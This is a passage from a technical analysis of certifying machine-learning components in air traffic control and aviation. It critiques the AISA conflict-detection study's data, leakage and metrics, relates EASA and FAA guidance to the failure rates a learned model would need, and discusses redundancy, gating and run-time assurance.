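### Step 3: fifteen days of traffic

The data came from the OpenSky Network, which collects the position reports that aircraft broadcast. The researchers used 15 days of traffic from June 2019 in one sector of Zurich's upper airspace, from 35,500 feet up. Most of the aircraft were cruising, and at least half of the samples had a vertical speed of exactly zero. The researchers removed duplicate tracks and tracks with ten or more errors, and filled each gap with the average of the values before and after it. They could not include weather data.

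Recorded traffic contains very few losses of separation, because controllers prevent them. The researchers therefore shifted trajectories in time. Two flights that crossed the same point 20 minutes apart were never in conflict, but if a program makes them enter the sector together, they may pass within a mile of each other. Both tracks keep their recorded speeds and turns. However, a turn in one may have been a controller's response to a third aircraft missing from the simulated pair, and the two flights may have met different winds.

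This produced 60,469 aircraft pairs and 2,841,803 samples. A sample is one pair at one moment, and each pair contributed between 1 and 900 samples, with an average of 47. Even after the shifting, only about 5% of the samples were situations of interest.

This imbalance can spoil the training, because a model that never warns is right 95% of the time, and a training procedure that only counts errors may not improve on it. Pérez-Castán and colleagues used cost-sensitive training, which penalizes errors on the rare class more heavily. With a weight of 19, for instance, the 5% of positive samples count as much as the other 95%. They found suitable weights by trying many values.

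Finally, the researchers used 63% of the data to train the models, 27% (the validation set) to compare and adjust them, and 10% (the test set) to measure their final performance.

### Steps 4 and 5: choosing and training the models

The researchers compared 15 algorithms for the classification and 17 for the distance. They removed inputs that did not affect the results, then adjusted the settings of the best algorithm. They chose extreme gradient boosting (XGBoost) for both predictions. XGBoost builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones, and its prediction is the sum of the trees' outputs.

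They used cross-validation to guard against overfitting, in which a model learns chance features of its training examples. The program splits the training data into several parts, trains on all but one, measures the error on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. They then retrained the chosen model on the training and validation sets together.

Picking the best of 15 candidates slightly inflates the chosen candidate's score, since some of its lead is luck. The test set corrects for this only if developers don't use it until the end. Cima and colleagues warn that testing several models on it can invalidate the guarantees unless developers control the procedure carefully. EASA adds that developers who change the data or the settings after a bad test result may need a new, independent test set.

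### Step 6: the headline scores

The trained models had a root mean square error of 3.3 nautical miles for distance and scored 0.99 on each of four classification metrics. For example, suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 samples are situations of interest.

- Accuracy is the share of all samples that the model classifies correctly.
- Recall is the share of real situations of interest that it finds. At 0.99 it finds 4,950 and misses 50.
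- Precision is the share of its warnings that are right. At 0.99 it gives about 50 false alarms.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either of them is low.
- Root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors weigh more. Four errors of 3.3 miles give an RMSE of 3.3 miles, and so do three perfect predictions with one error of 6.6 miles.

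An RMSE of 3.3 miles is large compared with a separation minimum of 5 miles. The detector may easily predict that two aircraft will pass 11 miles apart, outside the 10-mile margin, when they will actually pass 8 miles apart.

The classification scores are not quite consistent. With 50 misses and 50 false alarms, the model would be wrong on 100 samples in 100,000, which is an accuracy of 99.9%, not 99%. Rounding cannot explain the difference, but the researchers may have truncated the figure. Alternatively, the software may have averaged precision and recall over both classes, weighted by class size. Recall averaged this way always equals accuracy, and the easy negative samples dominate it. The model could then score 0.99 while missing as many as 1,000 of the 5,000 situations of interest.

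Precision also depends on how common situations of interest are, which the time-shifting largely determined here. If they were ten times rarer in real traffic, a model with the same recall and the same rate of false alarms on harmless pairs would find 495 of 500 and still give about 52 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 99% to about 90%.

### The claim of 99.9% success

Pérez-Castán and colleagues then combined the two predictions so that the tool would warn the controller only if the classifier predicted a situation of interest and the predicted distance was below 10 miles. They state that the combination matches reality in 99.9% of cases, although it misses 16% of the real situations of interest. They conclude that it cuts missed and false alerts to 0.1%.

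The 99.9% figure must measure something narrower than accuracy over all 100,000 samples. Missing 16% of the 5,000 situations of interest gives 800 errors, or 0.8% of all samples, which is eight times the total error that 99.9% accuracy would allow.

| What the 99.9% might measure | Value if 16% are missed | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions among all samples | 99.2% at most | No |
| Situations of interest found | 84% | No |
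| Cases without a warning that were really harmless | About 99.2% | No |
| Warnings that were right | 99.9%, with 4 false alarms to 4,200 correct warnings | Yes |
| Correct predictions where the two models agree | 99.9%, if the models disagree on nearly all the missed samples | Yes |

The fourth reading seems the most natural. A controller can be almost certain that a warning from the combined tool is right, but the absence of a warning is much less reassuring. The researchers point out that only 4.5% of the missed situations were actual conflicts. That is a small number, 36 in 100,000 samples, but the tool exists to detect these conflicts.

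Requiring two models to agree before warning always reduces false alarms but increases misses. Warning when either model does would miss no more than the better of the two. The researchers' choice to require agreement is reasonable if missed and false alerts are equally important, as they assumed, but a safety assessor would be unlikely to accept that assumption.

The misses are also counted per sample rather than per aircraft pair. The tool may miss a pair at one update and warn about it at the next, with enough time left to act. A safety assessment needs the number of pairs that received no warning in time, which can't be calculated from the share of missed samples.

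### Whether the same pair was in training and test

Pérez-Castán and colleagues describe shuffling as a step that randomly distributes the samples between the training and validation sets. Because this step distributes individual samples rather than whole pairs, a pair with 47 samples would have about two thirds of them in one set and one third in the other. If the program assigns each sample at random, about 86% of the validation samples have a sample from the same pair, immediately before or after them in time, in the training set.

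Developers call this leakage. Two neighbouring samples show the same two aircraft a short distance further along their tracks, and the correct answer is the same for both because the pair has only one closest point of approach. A model that memorises the answer for one sample can therefore give it for the other without learning anything about traffic. The researchers removed the time stamps, but the positions and speeds are still enough to recognise the pair. The validation scores are probably too high as a result, though the amount can't be calculated from the published figures. The comparison between algorithms may also have favoured those that memorise well.

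The researchers write that the test set should be completely new, but they do not say whether they set aside whole pairs or individual samples. If they drew individual samples, 99% of them would have a neighbour in the data used for the final training. They report that the test results stayed within 8% of the earlier ones, which they considered acceptable under a limit of 5–10%. This is weak evidence in either case, because leakage would make such agreement likely, and even without leakage a drop of 8% could take the F1 score from 0.99 to 0.91.

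Under EASA's 2024 guidance, the test set should share no data points with the training and validation sets, and independent sets should also have "a certain level of statistical independence". Splitting shuffled samples among the sets meets the first condition but not the second. EASA may accept some overlap for low-criticality applications.

Assigning whole pairs to one set or the other would remove the worst of the problem. Some would remain because every flight appears in many pairs (100 aircraft form 4,950). Splitting by day is safer, but airlines fly the same routes daily, so the best test would use traffic from another month.

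### Errors that change with time

Pérez-Castán and colleagues grouped the distance errors by the time left to the closest point of approach, in steps of 15 seconds, and found that the RMSE rose as the two aircraft came closer. The share of outliers, the errors far outside the usual spread, rose too. An air traffic expert would expect predictions to improve as the aircraft approach each other, because there is less time for anything to change. In the last step, outliers exceeded 7%, although the researchers considered anything above 1% unacceptable. The classifier's success rate was fairly steady until the last step, where it dropped.

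The average error stayed close to zero throughout, so looking only at the average would have hidden the problem. It was mostly slightly below zero, which means the model tended to predict too small a distance. Underestimating the distance is safer than overestimating it but produces more false alarms.

The researchers found no clear explanation for the growing errors. Part of the growth may come from a change in the mix of pairs rather than from worse predictions for any given pair. The last step contains almost twice as many samples as the one before, because it includes pairs that are already moving apart when they enter the sector and pairs at different flight levels, which never appear in the earlier steps. Following only the pairs that were already in the data 500 seconds before their closest point would settle this. The researchers plotted four individual pairs, and none showed a clear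 trend. For three, the error stayed within about 2 miles, while for the fourth it jumped by up to 8 miles from one prediction to the next.

Even so, this is a poor result. The learned model performs worst at the closest point of approach, where the minimum distance is the present distance and the tool can calculate it from the two positions. The straight-line formula used in conventional software becomes exact at that moment.

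Some of the predicted distances were also negative, which is impossible. No training example had a negative distance, but a boosted model adds up the corrections of many trees, and for a pair that will pass very close the sum can fall below zero. Developers could prevent this by training the model on the square root of the distance and squaring its output, so the researchers are too pessimistic when they write that no mechanism can directly prevent it during training. This change would not make the predictions accurate, though. One line of code can catch a negative distance, but a prediction of 12 miles for a pair that will pass at 4 looks normal.

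### One pair in five with a changing label

The classifier changed its answer at least once during the approach for 20.6% of the pairs. The true answer does not change, so each of these pairs received at least one wrong label. The researchers saw such changes where the model's estimated probability was around 50%.

This is compatible with an accuracy of 99%. If each of a pair's 47 samples had an independent 1% chance of error, about 38% of pairs (1 − 0.99⁴⁷) would have at least one wrong label. The real figure is lower, presumably because the errors cluster in difficult pairs. A controller who sees a warning appear, vanish and return will judge the tool to be less than 99% accurate.

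Pérez-Castán and colleagues suggest smoothing the distance predictions by averaging the last few. Averaging the last four would reduce an isolated jump of 8 miles to 2, but if an aircraft turned unexpectedly, the average would take four updates to show the full change.

EASA asks for a stability test in this step. The model is stable if changing the input by less than some δ changes the output by less than some ε. Pérez-Castán and colleagues describe such a test, but they report a comparison of standard deviations, with all predictions within three standard deviations. That comparison can't show whether a small error in a radar position would switch a particular warning on or off.

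### Whether EASA has answered the criticism

From these results, Pérez-Castán and colleagues concluded that the W-shaped process lacks time-dependent analysis. A developer could follow it, report one RMSE and one F1 score, and never discover that both vary during the approach. Because an expert's expectation had led them to find this variation, they also objected that EASA did not ask experts how the system should behave. Both criticisms concern EASA's first guidance, from 2021.

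The learning-assurance objectives in Issue 02, the 2024 version, do not require applicants to report errors by time to an event, but applicants can choose to do so. They could make the time to the closest point a parameter of the operational design domain. Because EASA expects an evaluation that covers every pair of such parameters, they would then have to report, for example, the error at two minutes for level flights and for climbing ones. They could also write requirements for each time band, such as an RMSE below 1 mile in the last two minutes, which EASA would expect them to test. EASA also wants specialists to check the domain's parameters and their ranges, but an applicant who does not think of time can still miss the problem.

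EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 does not mention time-dependent analysis either. On this evidence, the criticism still holds for explicit requirements.

### Are the data complete?

EASA commissioned the MLEAP research project to find practical ways of meeting the hardest objectives. The French testing laboratory LNE, Airbus Protect and the software company Numalis carried it out from May 2022 to May 2024, with 1.475 million euros from the EU's Horizon Europe programme, according to EASA. They used three aviation cases: transcribing controllers' spoken instructions, finding damage in images of aircraft, and ACAS Xu, a system that keeps drones clear of other aircraft.

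Completeness means that the data cover the whole operational design domain, and representativeness means that they occur in the same proportions as in real use. In *MLEAP*, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that affect these two properties. None of the methods they tested could isolate even some of the factors, and all the methods needed careful expert interpretation. They recommend combining several methods.

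Principal component analysis, which EASA mentions, compresses many variables into two or three that people can plot. An empty patch in a plot of the conflict data's 36 variables, like an empty box of the input space, could be a gap in the records or a combination of values that no flight can have. EASA suggests checking representativeness with statistical tests that compare distributions. Comparing the June 2019 altitudes with those of a recent January would be simple and might show whether the model could be used in winter. The same test on the minimum distances would fail by design, because the time-shifting produced far more close encounters than real traffic has.

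In MLEAP, Belkacem and colleagues also tried two remedies for unbalanced data on the ACAS Xu model. Neither clearly improved the model's performance on new inputs, though the researchers do not rule out a benefit for stability. The cost-sensitive training of the conflict detector may have worked better, but the detector's developers would have to show this with results for the rare class alone.

### How far the test results generalise

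EASA asks applicants for a generalisation bound on the gap between the measured error and the true one. In a classical version, where d is the complexity of the model family and n the number of training samples, the gap is, with probability 1 − δ, below

√[ (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n ]

For the conflict study's 1.79 million training samples, an assumed complexity of 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound allows a gap of up to 18 percentage points. A bound that large is useless for a model with an error of 1%. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large models. Belkacem and colleagues obtained precise bounds for moderately sized networks, but inconclusive results for deep ones.

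Developers can also derive a bound from the test set alone, whatever the complexity of the model. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error rate differs from the measured one by no more than √[ln(2/δ) / 2n], again with probability 1 − δ, if the n test cases are independent. The conflict study's test set has about 284,000 samples, which would give a margin of 0.25 percentage points if they were all independent. But samples of the same pair are not independent, which is also why they can cause leakage. If the test set contains about 6,000 separate pairs, and developers count a pair as an error when the model gets it wrong, the margin is 1.7 points. The actual margin is wider still, because pairs that share a flight are not independent either.

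All these bounds apply to an average, and Belkacem and colleagues ask what 95% accuracy means if nobody knows how the remaining 5% is distributed. Many of the conflict detector's errors occurred in the last seconds before the closest point, which a developer relying on the average would not have known.

### Steps 7 to 11: from the trained model to the control room

The remaining steps concern a finished product. In step 7, developers convert the trained model to run on the operational computer. Each tree in the conflict detector compares inputs with thresholds, so if the new computer stores numbers with fewer digits, a value just below a threshold may be rounded above it and change the prediction. In step 8, developers repeat the tests on the converted model and connect it to the rest of the system. The detector's performance can change a lot at this point. Inside AISA's full prototype, its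 accuracy was only about 70%.

Step 9 is to confirm that the data and tests covered the domain. Covering all pairs of parameters requires far less data than covering every combination of all the inputs. With 20 inputs divided into three ranges each, there are 190 pairs with nine combinations each, or 1,710 combinations to cover instead of 3.5 billion. A million records could cover most of the 1,710, but a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide could still escape. Steps 10 and 11 compare the results with the requirements, which a project that began at step 3 does not have.

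AISA's successor, AWARE, instead detects conflicts with a deterministic calculation, which Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues (2026) describe in *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* as chosen because controllers must be able to interpret the tool. It uses the predicted trajectories of two aircraft to compute their separation up to 15 minutes ahead, and reports conflicts and situations of interest within the same 10 miles. For ten aircraft (45 pairs), this takes less than a second. Developers can trace the calculation to its requirements in the ordinary way. However, its false and missed alerts depend mainly on the accuracy of the trajectory predictions, and if a learned model supplies those, that model will need its own learning assurance.

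## From a safety target to a required model performance

AISA's researchers set no limit on how many conflicts their detector could miss, so its test results could not be judged a pass or a fail. In an aviation project, such a limit comes from a safety assessment. Engineers set a permitted failure rate for the whole system based on the harm a failure could do, then divide that rate among the system's parts, including the learned model. The developers then have to convert the model's share, a rate per hour or per flight, into something they can measure on test data.

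### How severity becomes a permitted rate

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for large aeroplanes, gives the maximum acceptable average probability per flight hour for each class of failure. The last column of this table shows how many hours of failure-free testing would support each rate, using a formula derived below.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
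|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | 3,000 |
| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | 3 billion |

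The FAA does not require applicants to calculate the rate of minor failure conditions. For catastrophic failure conditions, a low rate is not enough, because no single failure may cause one, however rare that failure is.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the figure of one in a billion comes from. The objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

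The FAA wrote this scale for aircraft. An air navigation service provider sets its own targets for ground equipment, but the reasoning is the same. EASA will at first accept learned components only at assurance levels C and D, so the rows for major and minor failures matter most for now.

### Why a learned model has a failure rate

Conventional software has an assurance level but no permitted failure rate. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, explains that these rates apply to hardware because only hardware is considered to fail at random. A faulty line of code gives the same wrong result every time it receives the same input, so engineers try to prevent the fault rather than estimate how often it will occur.

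A model that no longer learns is just as deterministic. However, Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, argues that it still has a meaningful probability of failure, because its inputs arrive at random. This probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs on which the model is wrong:

p = Σ Pr(x), over every input x for which the output f(x) is incorrect

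A conflict detector that is wrong about every steep descent will therefore fail more often in a sector where many aircraft descend than in one where most are cruising, so its failure rate means little without a description of the traffic.

Pai expects authorities to require failure rates for learned components in addition to assurance levels. EASA's 2024 guidance does not explain how to derive a model's requirements from such a rate.

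For a model that predicts a number, developers must also decide how large an error counts as a failure. Dalla Corte proposes measuring the exceedance rate, the share of predictions whose error is above a set threshold. The AISA detector's root mean square error of 3.3 nautical miles does not determine this share. If its errors followed a normal distribution, about 13% of them would exceed 5 miles. If instead 1% of its predictions were off by 33 miles and the rest were exact, the root mean square error would be the same, but only 1% of the errors would exceed 5 miles. Dalla Corte leaves converting such measures into a probability per flight hour to future work.

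### What failure-free hours can prove

The most direct way to demonstrate a failure rate is to run the system and count. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). If a test of n hours ends without a failure, the 95% upper limit on λ is the rate at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / n

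Showing that a system meets a target of one failure in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 test hours without a failure. That is 34 years of continuous operation at one controller workstation, or ten months at forty. A target of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion test hours, or about 340,000 years at one workstation. If one failure occurs during the test, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of test hours, so the first target needs about 470,000 hours instead of 300,000.

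A good module can easily fail this test. A module that fails at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 hours without a failure, and one that fails at a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. Hours that a module runs alongside the legacy system before handover can count towards the total, but they are unlikely to be enough for failures classed as more severe than major.

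Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula treats every hour as an independent trial. Airlines fly much the same schedule every week, and a deterministic model gives nearly the same outputs for nearly the same inputs, so each additional routine week adds little evidence. Forty sectors flown under the same line of thunderstorms are also closer to one observation than to forty. If each stretch of ten hours succeeds or fails as a whole, 300,000 hours contain only 30,000 independent observations. The upper limit on the share of hours with a failure is then one in 10,000, ten times higher than the formula suggests. The estimate also doesn't cover conditions that never occurred during the test, such as winter winds in a summer trial.

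### From missed samples to missed conflicts

A model's score on test data is usually a share of samples or images, while the safety target is a rate per hour. To connect them, developers need to know how often the dangerous situation arises and what else might catch a failure.

Suppose a sector has one real conflict every ten hours, and the safety assessment permits one conflict without a warning every 100,000 hours. There will be 10,000 conflicts in that time. If the detector is the only protection, it can miss at most one in 10,000. If an independent automatic alert catches 99 of every 100 conflicts the detector misses, the detector can miss at most one in 100.

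An assessor can't simply add the controller to this calculation as another component that catches 99 out of 100. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify crew errors. Under its guidance for aircraft, an assessment may assume that people respond to a failure if they will recognise its indication and can act on it without excessive workload. But a conflict detector gives no indication when it misses a pair, so the controller has nothing to recognise.

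The permitted miss rate in this example is per pair of aircraft, whereas AISA's recall of 0.99 was per sample. With 1,000 conflicting pairs and 47 samples per pair, a recall of 0.99 leaves 470 missed samples, however they are distributed among the pairs. If they belong to 470 different pairs, each pair loses one prediction out of 47 and the controller still gets a warning about all of them. If they are all the samples from ten pairs, the controller gets no warning about ten conflicts in 10,000 hours, which is 100 times the permitted rate.

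### A braking alert worked through

Pai carries out the whole derivation for an aircraft emergency braking system. A forward-facing camera takes images while the aircraft taxis, and a neural network searches each one for "No Entry" signs. If it finds a sign in enough of the last 12 images, the system warns the crew. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai leaves that function out. The example comes from an earlier safety assessment by Dmitriev, Rhein and Beller, and Pai corrects the fault tree in that assessment.

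Pilots are still responsible for seeing the signs, so losing the alert is a minor failure, with a permitted rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, which traces a system failure back to failures of its parts, limits missed signs to 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, partly because an average flight encounters two signs. All the images pass through a single channel, so a fault in any part of it disables the alert.

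The alert requires detections in at least 6 of the 12 images, which means that it fails if the network misses 7 or more. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, the alert fails with probability

P = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. P reaches the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, which gives P = 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one image in ten can thus satisfy a target of one missed sign in 5,000. The earlier assessment had allowed a miss rate of 0.19 and required only 5 detections. By the formula above, that combination would fail at 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice Pai's target.

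Developers must then show that the network's real miss rate is close to the one they measure. Pai allows a difference of 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and accepts a probability of one in 1,000 that the difference is larger. By Hoeffding's inequality, this requires 26,393 independent images.

The weak point is the assumption that the network misses images independently. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots and has 85 metres in which to detect the sign, warn the pilot and stop. The pilot's reaction takes 3 seconds and the braking about 20 metres, which leaves roughly 1.2 seconds for the 12 images, so they are almost identical.

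Suppose that low sun affects 1% of sign encounters, and that the network misses the sign in 80% of images in low sun and in 9.3% of images otherwise. Its average miss rate is still the required 10%. But in low sun the alert fails 98% of the time, so it fails in almost 1% of all encounters, which is 49 times the target.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but replies that the formula only sets the requirements, which developers must then verify with realistic image sequences, including the requirement on the alert as a whole. This is a fair defence, but meeting the limit of 0.1 per image then proves little by itself. By the 3/n rule, verifying the 2 × 10⁻⁴ requirement directly would take 15,000 taxi operations without a missed sign. Pai also notes that the requirements are too lenient because they leave out false detections. Pai did not test a network against them.

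### Keeping the consequences minor

Designers can require less of a model by limiting the harm its failures can cause. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, argue that a learned component whose failure would have only minor effects can satisfy the existing software standard without new rules. They consider a deep neural network that stays fixed after training.

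The argument depends on where the model enters the development process. Engineers train it as part of designing the system, then hand it to the software team as a finished design. In DO-178C terms, the network's weights become low-level requirements, from which programmers write the code. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so it does not matter that nobody can trace the weights to anything, and it does not require statement coverage. The software team must still test the high-level requirements, such as detecting a certain sign from a certain distance, but can do this in the ordinary way.

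The argument is a sound reading of the standard, but it succeeds because level D requires so little. It shows that a developer can comply, but not how often the network will be wrong. It fails at level C, where the objectives for low-level requirements apply. Dmitriev and his co-authors analysed the standard but did not certify a product.

Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) build on this work in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* by scoring the evidence behind a level D system from 0 to 100. They tried the method on a network that identifies military and civilian vehicles from the air. The score is a weighted sum, so high marks for configuration management can offset low ones in robustness tests. The score can help a team find gaps in its evidence, but it does not convert into a failure rate.

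### Two channels and their common causes

When a failure would be worse than minor, a design can use two channels that do the same job in different ways. If the channels fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂ in a given hour, the probability that both fail is

P(both) = p₁ × P(channel 2 fails, given that channel 1 has failed)

The probability that both channels fail together equals p₁ × p₂, the product of their individual failure probabilities, only if the failures are independent. In that case, two channels that each fail in one hour out of 1,000 would fail together in one hour out of a million.

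Suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause shared by both channels, such as a bad radar track that feeds both. The shared cause makes both fail with probability 5 × 10⁻⁵. Their separate failures coincide with probability (9.5 × 10⁻⁴)², or about 9 × 10⁻⁷. The total is 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, about 50 times the 10⁻⁶ obtained by multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities. Making the separate failures ten times rarer would hardly change the total, because nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. For this reason, the FAA asks applicants to look for events that could disable several channels at once.

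Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, built a two-channel system that reads airport signs through a camera. It could trigger a cockpit warning or automatic braking, for example when an aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission. They assigned level D to each of the two networks and claimed level C for the whole system.

They made the two networks as different as they could and had different people develop them. One is YOLOv2, a fast detector with a 19-layer core, built in MATLAB and trained on images from the FlightGear simulator. The other is Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector with a 50-layer core, built in Python and trained on images from the X-Plane simulator.

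A monitor compares the two networks' outputs and passes on a result only if both report the same type of sign in roughly the same place. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid. The places count as matching if the area where the two predicted boxes overlap is at least 32% of the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size can meet this threshold when only about half of each overlaps the other. The researchers chose the threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, and did not derive it from a permitted rate of wrong readings.

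The researchers examined 23 objectives in the software standards that apply at level C but not at level D. They met 14 directly and covered four more by testing the networks instead of the final code. The other five concern traceability and test coverage, which a neural network cannot provide in the usual form. For these, they relied on the architecture, arguing that the monitor would stop an error in either network.

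According to Dalla Corte, developers can use a system's architecture to justify a lower assurance level for a component in conventional systems, but not yet in AI-based ones. If that is right, each network would have to reach level C by itself, and the argument for the five remaining objectives would fail.

Although their designs differ, the networks also share data requirements, which list three airports, four types of weather and distances between 10 and 16 metres. The requirements include morning, afternoon, dawn and dusk, but not night, so the networks may never have been given an image of a sign in the dark. All the images are simulated. A joint failure rate depends on how often the networks make the same mistake, which the researchers did not measure.

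The comparison also protects against wrong readings better than against missed signs. If each network independently misses 2% of signs, the monitor withholds the output for about 4%, since one miss is enough to cause a disagreement. This is a reasonable tradeoff if the system alerts the crew when it marks an output invalid, but if it stays silent, the crew is worse off than with either network alone.

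As a second channel, a knowledge graph differs more from a neural-network conflict detector than another neural network would, because people write the graph's rules. The detector and the graph may still share input data.

### Gated outputs in vision-based landing

Gating means discarding a model's output unless it passes certain tests. Confidence gating tests a score that the model attaches to each output. This removes many errors with little overhead, but a model can give a wrong output a high score, particularly when the input is unlike its training data. Designers therefore add tests that do not depend on this score.

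*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes both kinds in a landing system for autonomous aircraft. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, which was developing an autonomous cargo aircraft. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in a camera image, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from them. The system discards detections with a confidence below 0.7. A health monitor checks whether the corners form a plausible runway, whether it is the expected one, and whether the calculated position has jumped. The aircraft also compares the result with satellite navigation and the radio beams of the instrument landing system.

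The paper classifies a failure to detect the runway as major, which leads to level C and a target of 10⁻⁴ per approach. For a one-hour flight, that is ten times the hourly rate for major failures in the FAA's table, though the FAA wrote the table for large aeroplanes and Xwing flies small ones. A rate per approach suits a function that operates only during the approach, but it isn't directly comparable with a rate per hour.

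The gates protect the aircraft from a wrong position. They do not help to meet this target, which concerns runways that the system fails to detect, and every correct detection that a gate discards adds to those failures. The design is acceptable because the aircraft has other guidance when the camera system provides none. A conflict detector would need a visible "no prediction" mark to make discarding outputs acceptable, because controllers could otherwise mistake a discarded output for an all-clear.

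The test set had 3,488 real images from only nine flights. Each landing sequence was kept entirely within one data set, which avoids the leakage that may have affected AISA's detector. Even if the network had found the runway on all nine approaches, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be 28% per approach. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁴ by counting would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure.

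They instead used Bayesian safety validation, which runs the network on a few simulated landing approaches, fits a simple approximation of where it succeeds and fails, and uses this to choose the next approaches to simulate. The method then weights the failures by how often the corresponding conditions occur in real flights. The example varied only the distance to the runway and the angle of descent. They stopped it early, after 33 rounds, to illustrate what happens when a system misses its target. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³ per approach, 58 times the target.

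One remedy Durand and colleagues propose is to improve the network. The certification team would tell the developers only what kinds of failures occurred, so that they could not train on the test cases. Another is to narrow the operational design domain. They suggest that switching the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway would meet the 10⁻⁴ requirement without improving the network, because it would no longer operate where it fails most. The calculation depends on the accuracy of the simulator, which they propose to check with flight tests. They wrote that the work was supporting an FAA certification process, but did not report an approval.

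### Detecting inputs outside the domain

A narrower domain helps only if the system can detect when it has left that domain. Distance to the runway is easy to measure, but conditions such as unusual traffic or a dirty camera lens are harder to check.

The simplest test compares each input with its permitted range. A test against AISA's limits would have excluded an emergency descent. But a range test accepts an unfamiliar combination of values, such as a slow aircraft climbing steeply at high altitude, if each value occurs somewhere in the data. Out-of-distribution detection looks for such combinations, for instance by measuring how far a new input is from its nearest neighbours in the training data. Pai holds that a system's architecture must provide both tests, so that the model receives only inputs that are within its domain and resemble its training data.

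Detecting inputs outside the domain and passing them to another function can greatly reduce errors. Suppose that 1% of inputs lie outside the domain, and that the model gets half of these wrong but only one in 10,000 of the others. Overall, it gets about 51 inputs in 10,000 wrong. If a detector catches 95% of the outside inputs and the other function handles them correctly, the figure falls to about 3.5.

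Most of the remaining errors come from out-of-distribution inputs that the detector missed. The detector's miss rate is therefore a safety requirement, and it is difficult to verify because nobody has a representative sample of unexpected inputs. Dmitriev and colleagues left out-of-distribution detection for future work, although both of their networks would benefit from it.

### Run-time assurance

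Once a system has rejected a model's output, something else has to do the job. In run-time assurance, a simple function that developers have verified by conventional means takes over. ASTM International, a standards organisation, describes the approach for aircraft in its standard F3269. The design has four parts:

- the complex function, such as a neural network that steers the aircraft along a taxiway
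- a monitor that watches for a limit that the aircraft must not cross, such as 2 metres from the centre line
- a backup function, such as braking to a stop
- a switch that gives control to the backup when the monitor detects a problem

The monitor must act early enough for the backup to succeed. If the aircraft needs 20 metres to stop, a warning at the edge of the taxiway is too late.

With this design, the safety case depends mainly on the simple parts. If the network does something unsafe once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one such event in 1,000, the combined rate is once in a million hours, assuming the backup works and the failures are independent. The FAA makes a similar calculation for a protective device that may already have failed without anyone noticing. If the probability that it has failed is one in 1,000, the function it protects must fail no more than once in a million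 hours to keep the rate of catastrophic outcomes to one in a billion hours.

The monitor needs its own safety assessment. Under the FAA guidance, the loss of a failure warning counts as a major failure unless the applicant can show otherwise. Applicants must also consider unwanted alerts, because a monitor that trips too often can make the network useless, and people may start to ignore the monitor's alerts.

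Run-time assurance works best where software can detect danger without needing the correct answer. For example, it can measure the distance from a centre line regardless of the network's output. A conflict prediction is harder to check, because eight minutes before the closest point of approach nobody knows how near the aircraft will come. The straight-line formula can serve as the backup, but it is a poor monitor that far ahead, because its result may differ from the learned model's when the model has correctly predicted a planned turn.

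The formula becomes more reliable as the aircraft get closer, while the errors of AISA's detector grew. A sensible design could use the learned model for early predictions and the formula for the last two minutes and for any pair of aircraft outside the model's domain. The controller would then still get a prediction for an aircraft in an emergency descent. Two minutes is a guess, and developers would have to determine when to switch by comparing the errors of both methods on recorded traffic.

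## Building a knowledge graph of air traffic

A knowledge graph can act as a second channel beside a conflict detector only if it holds the right facts when a prediction arrives. According to one rule of thumb, building a useful knowledge graph takes "10,000 pairs of hands". Schrefl and colleagues, who built the AISA graph, consider the effort prohibitive even if the true number is a tenth of that. Air traffic also changes constantly, so most facts about it are soon out of date. The team reduced the work by starting from data models that aviation already uses.

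### From exchange models to a vocabulary

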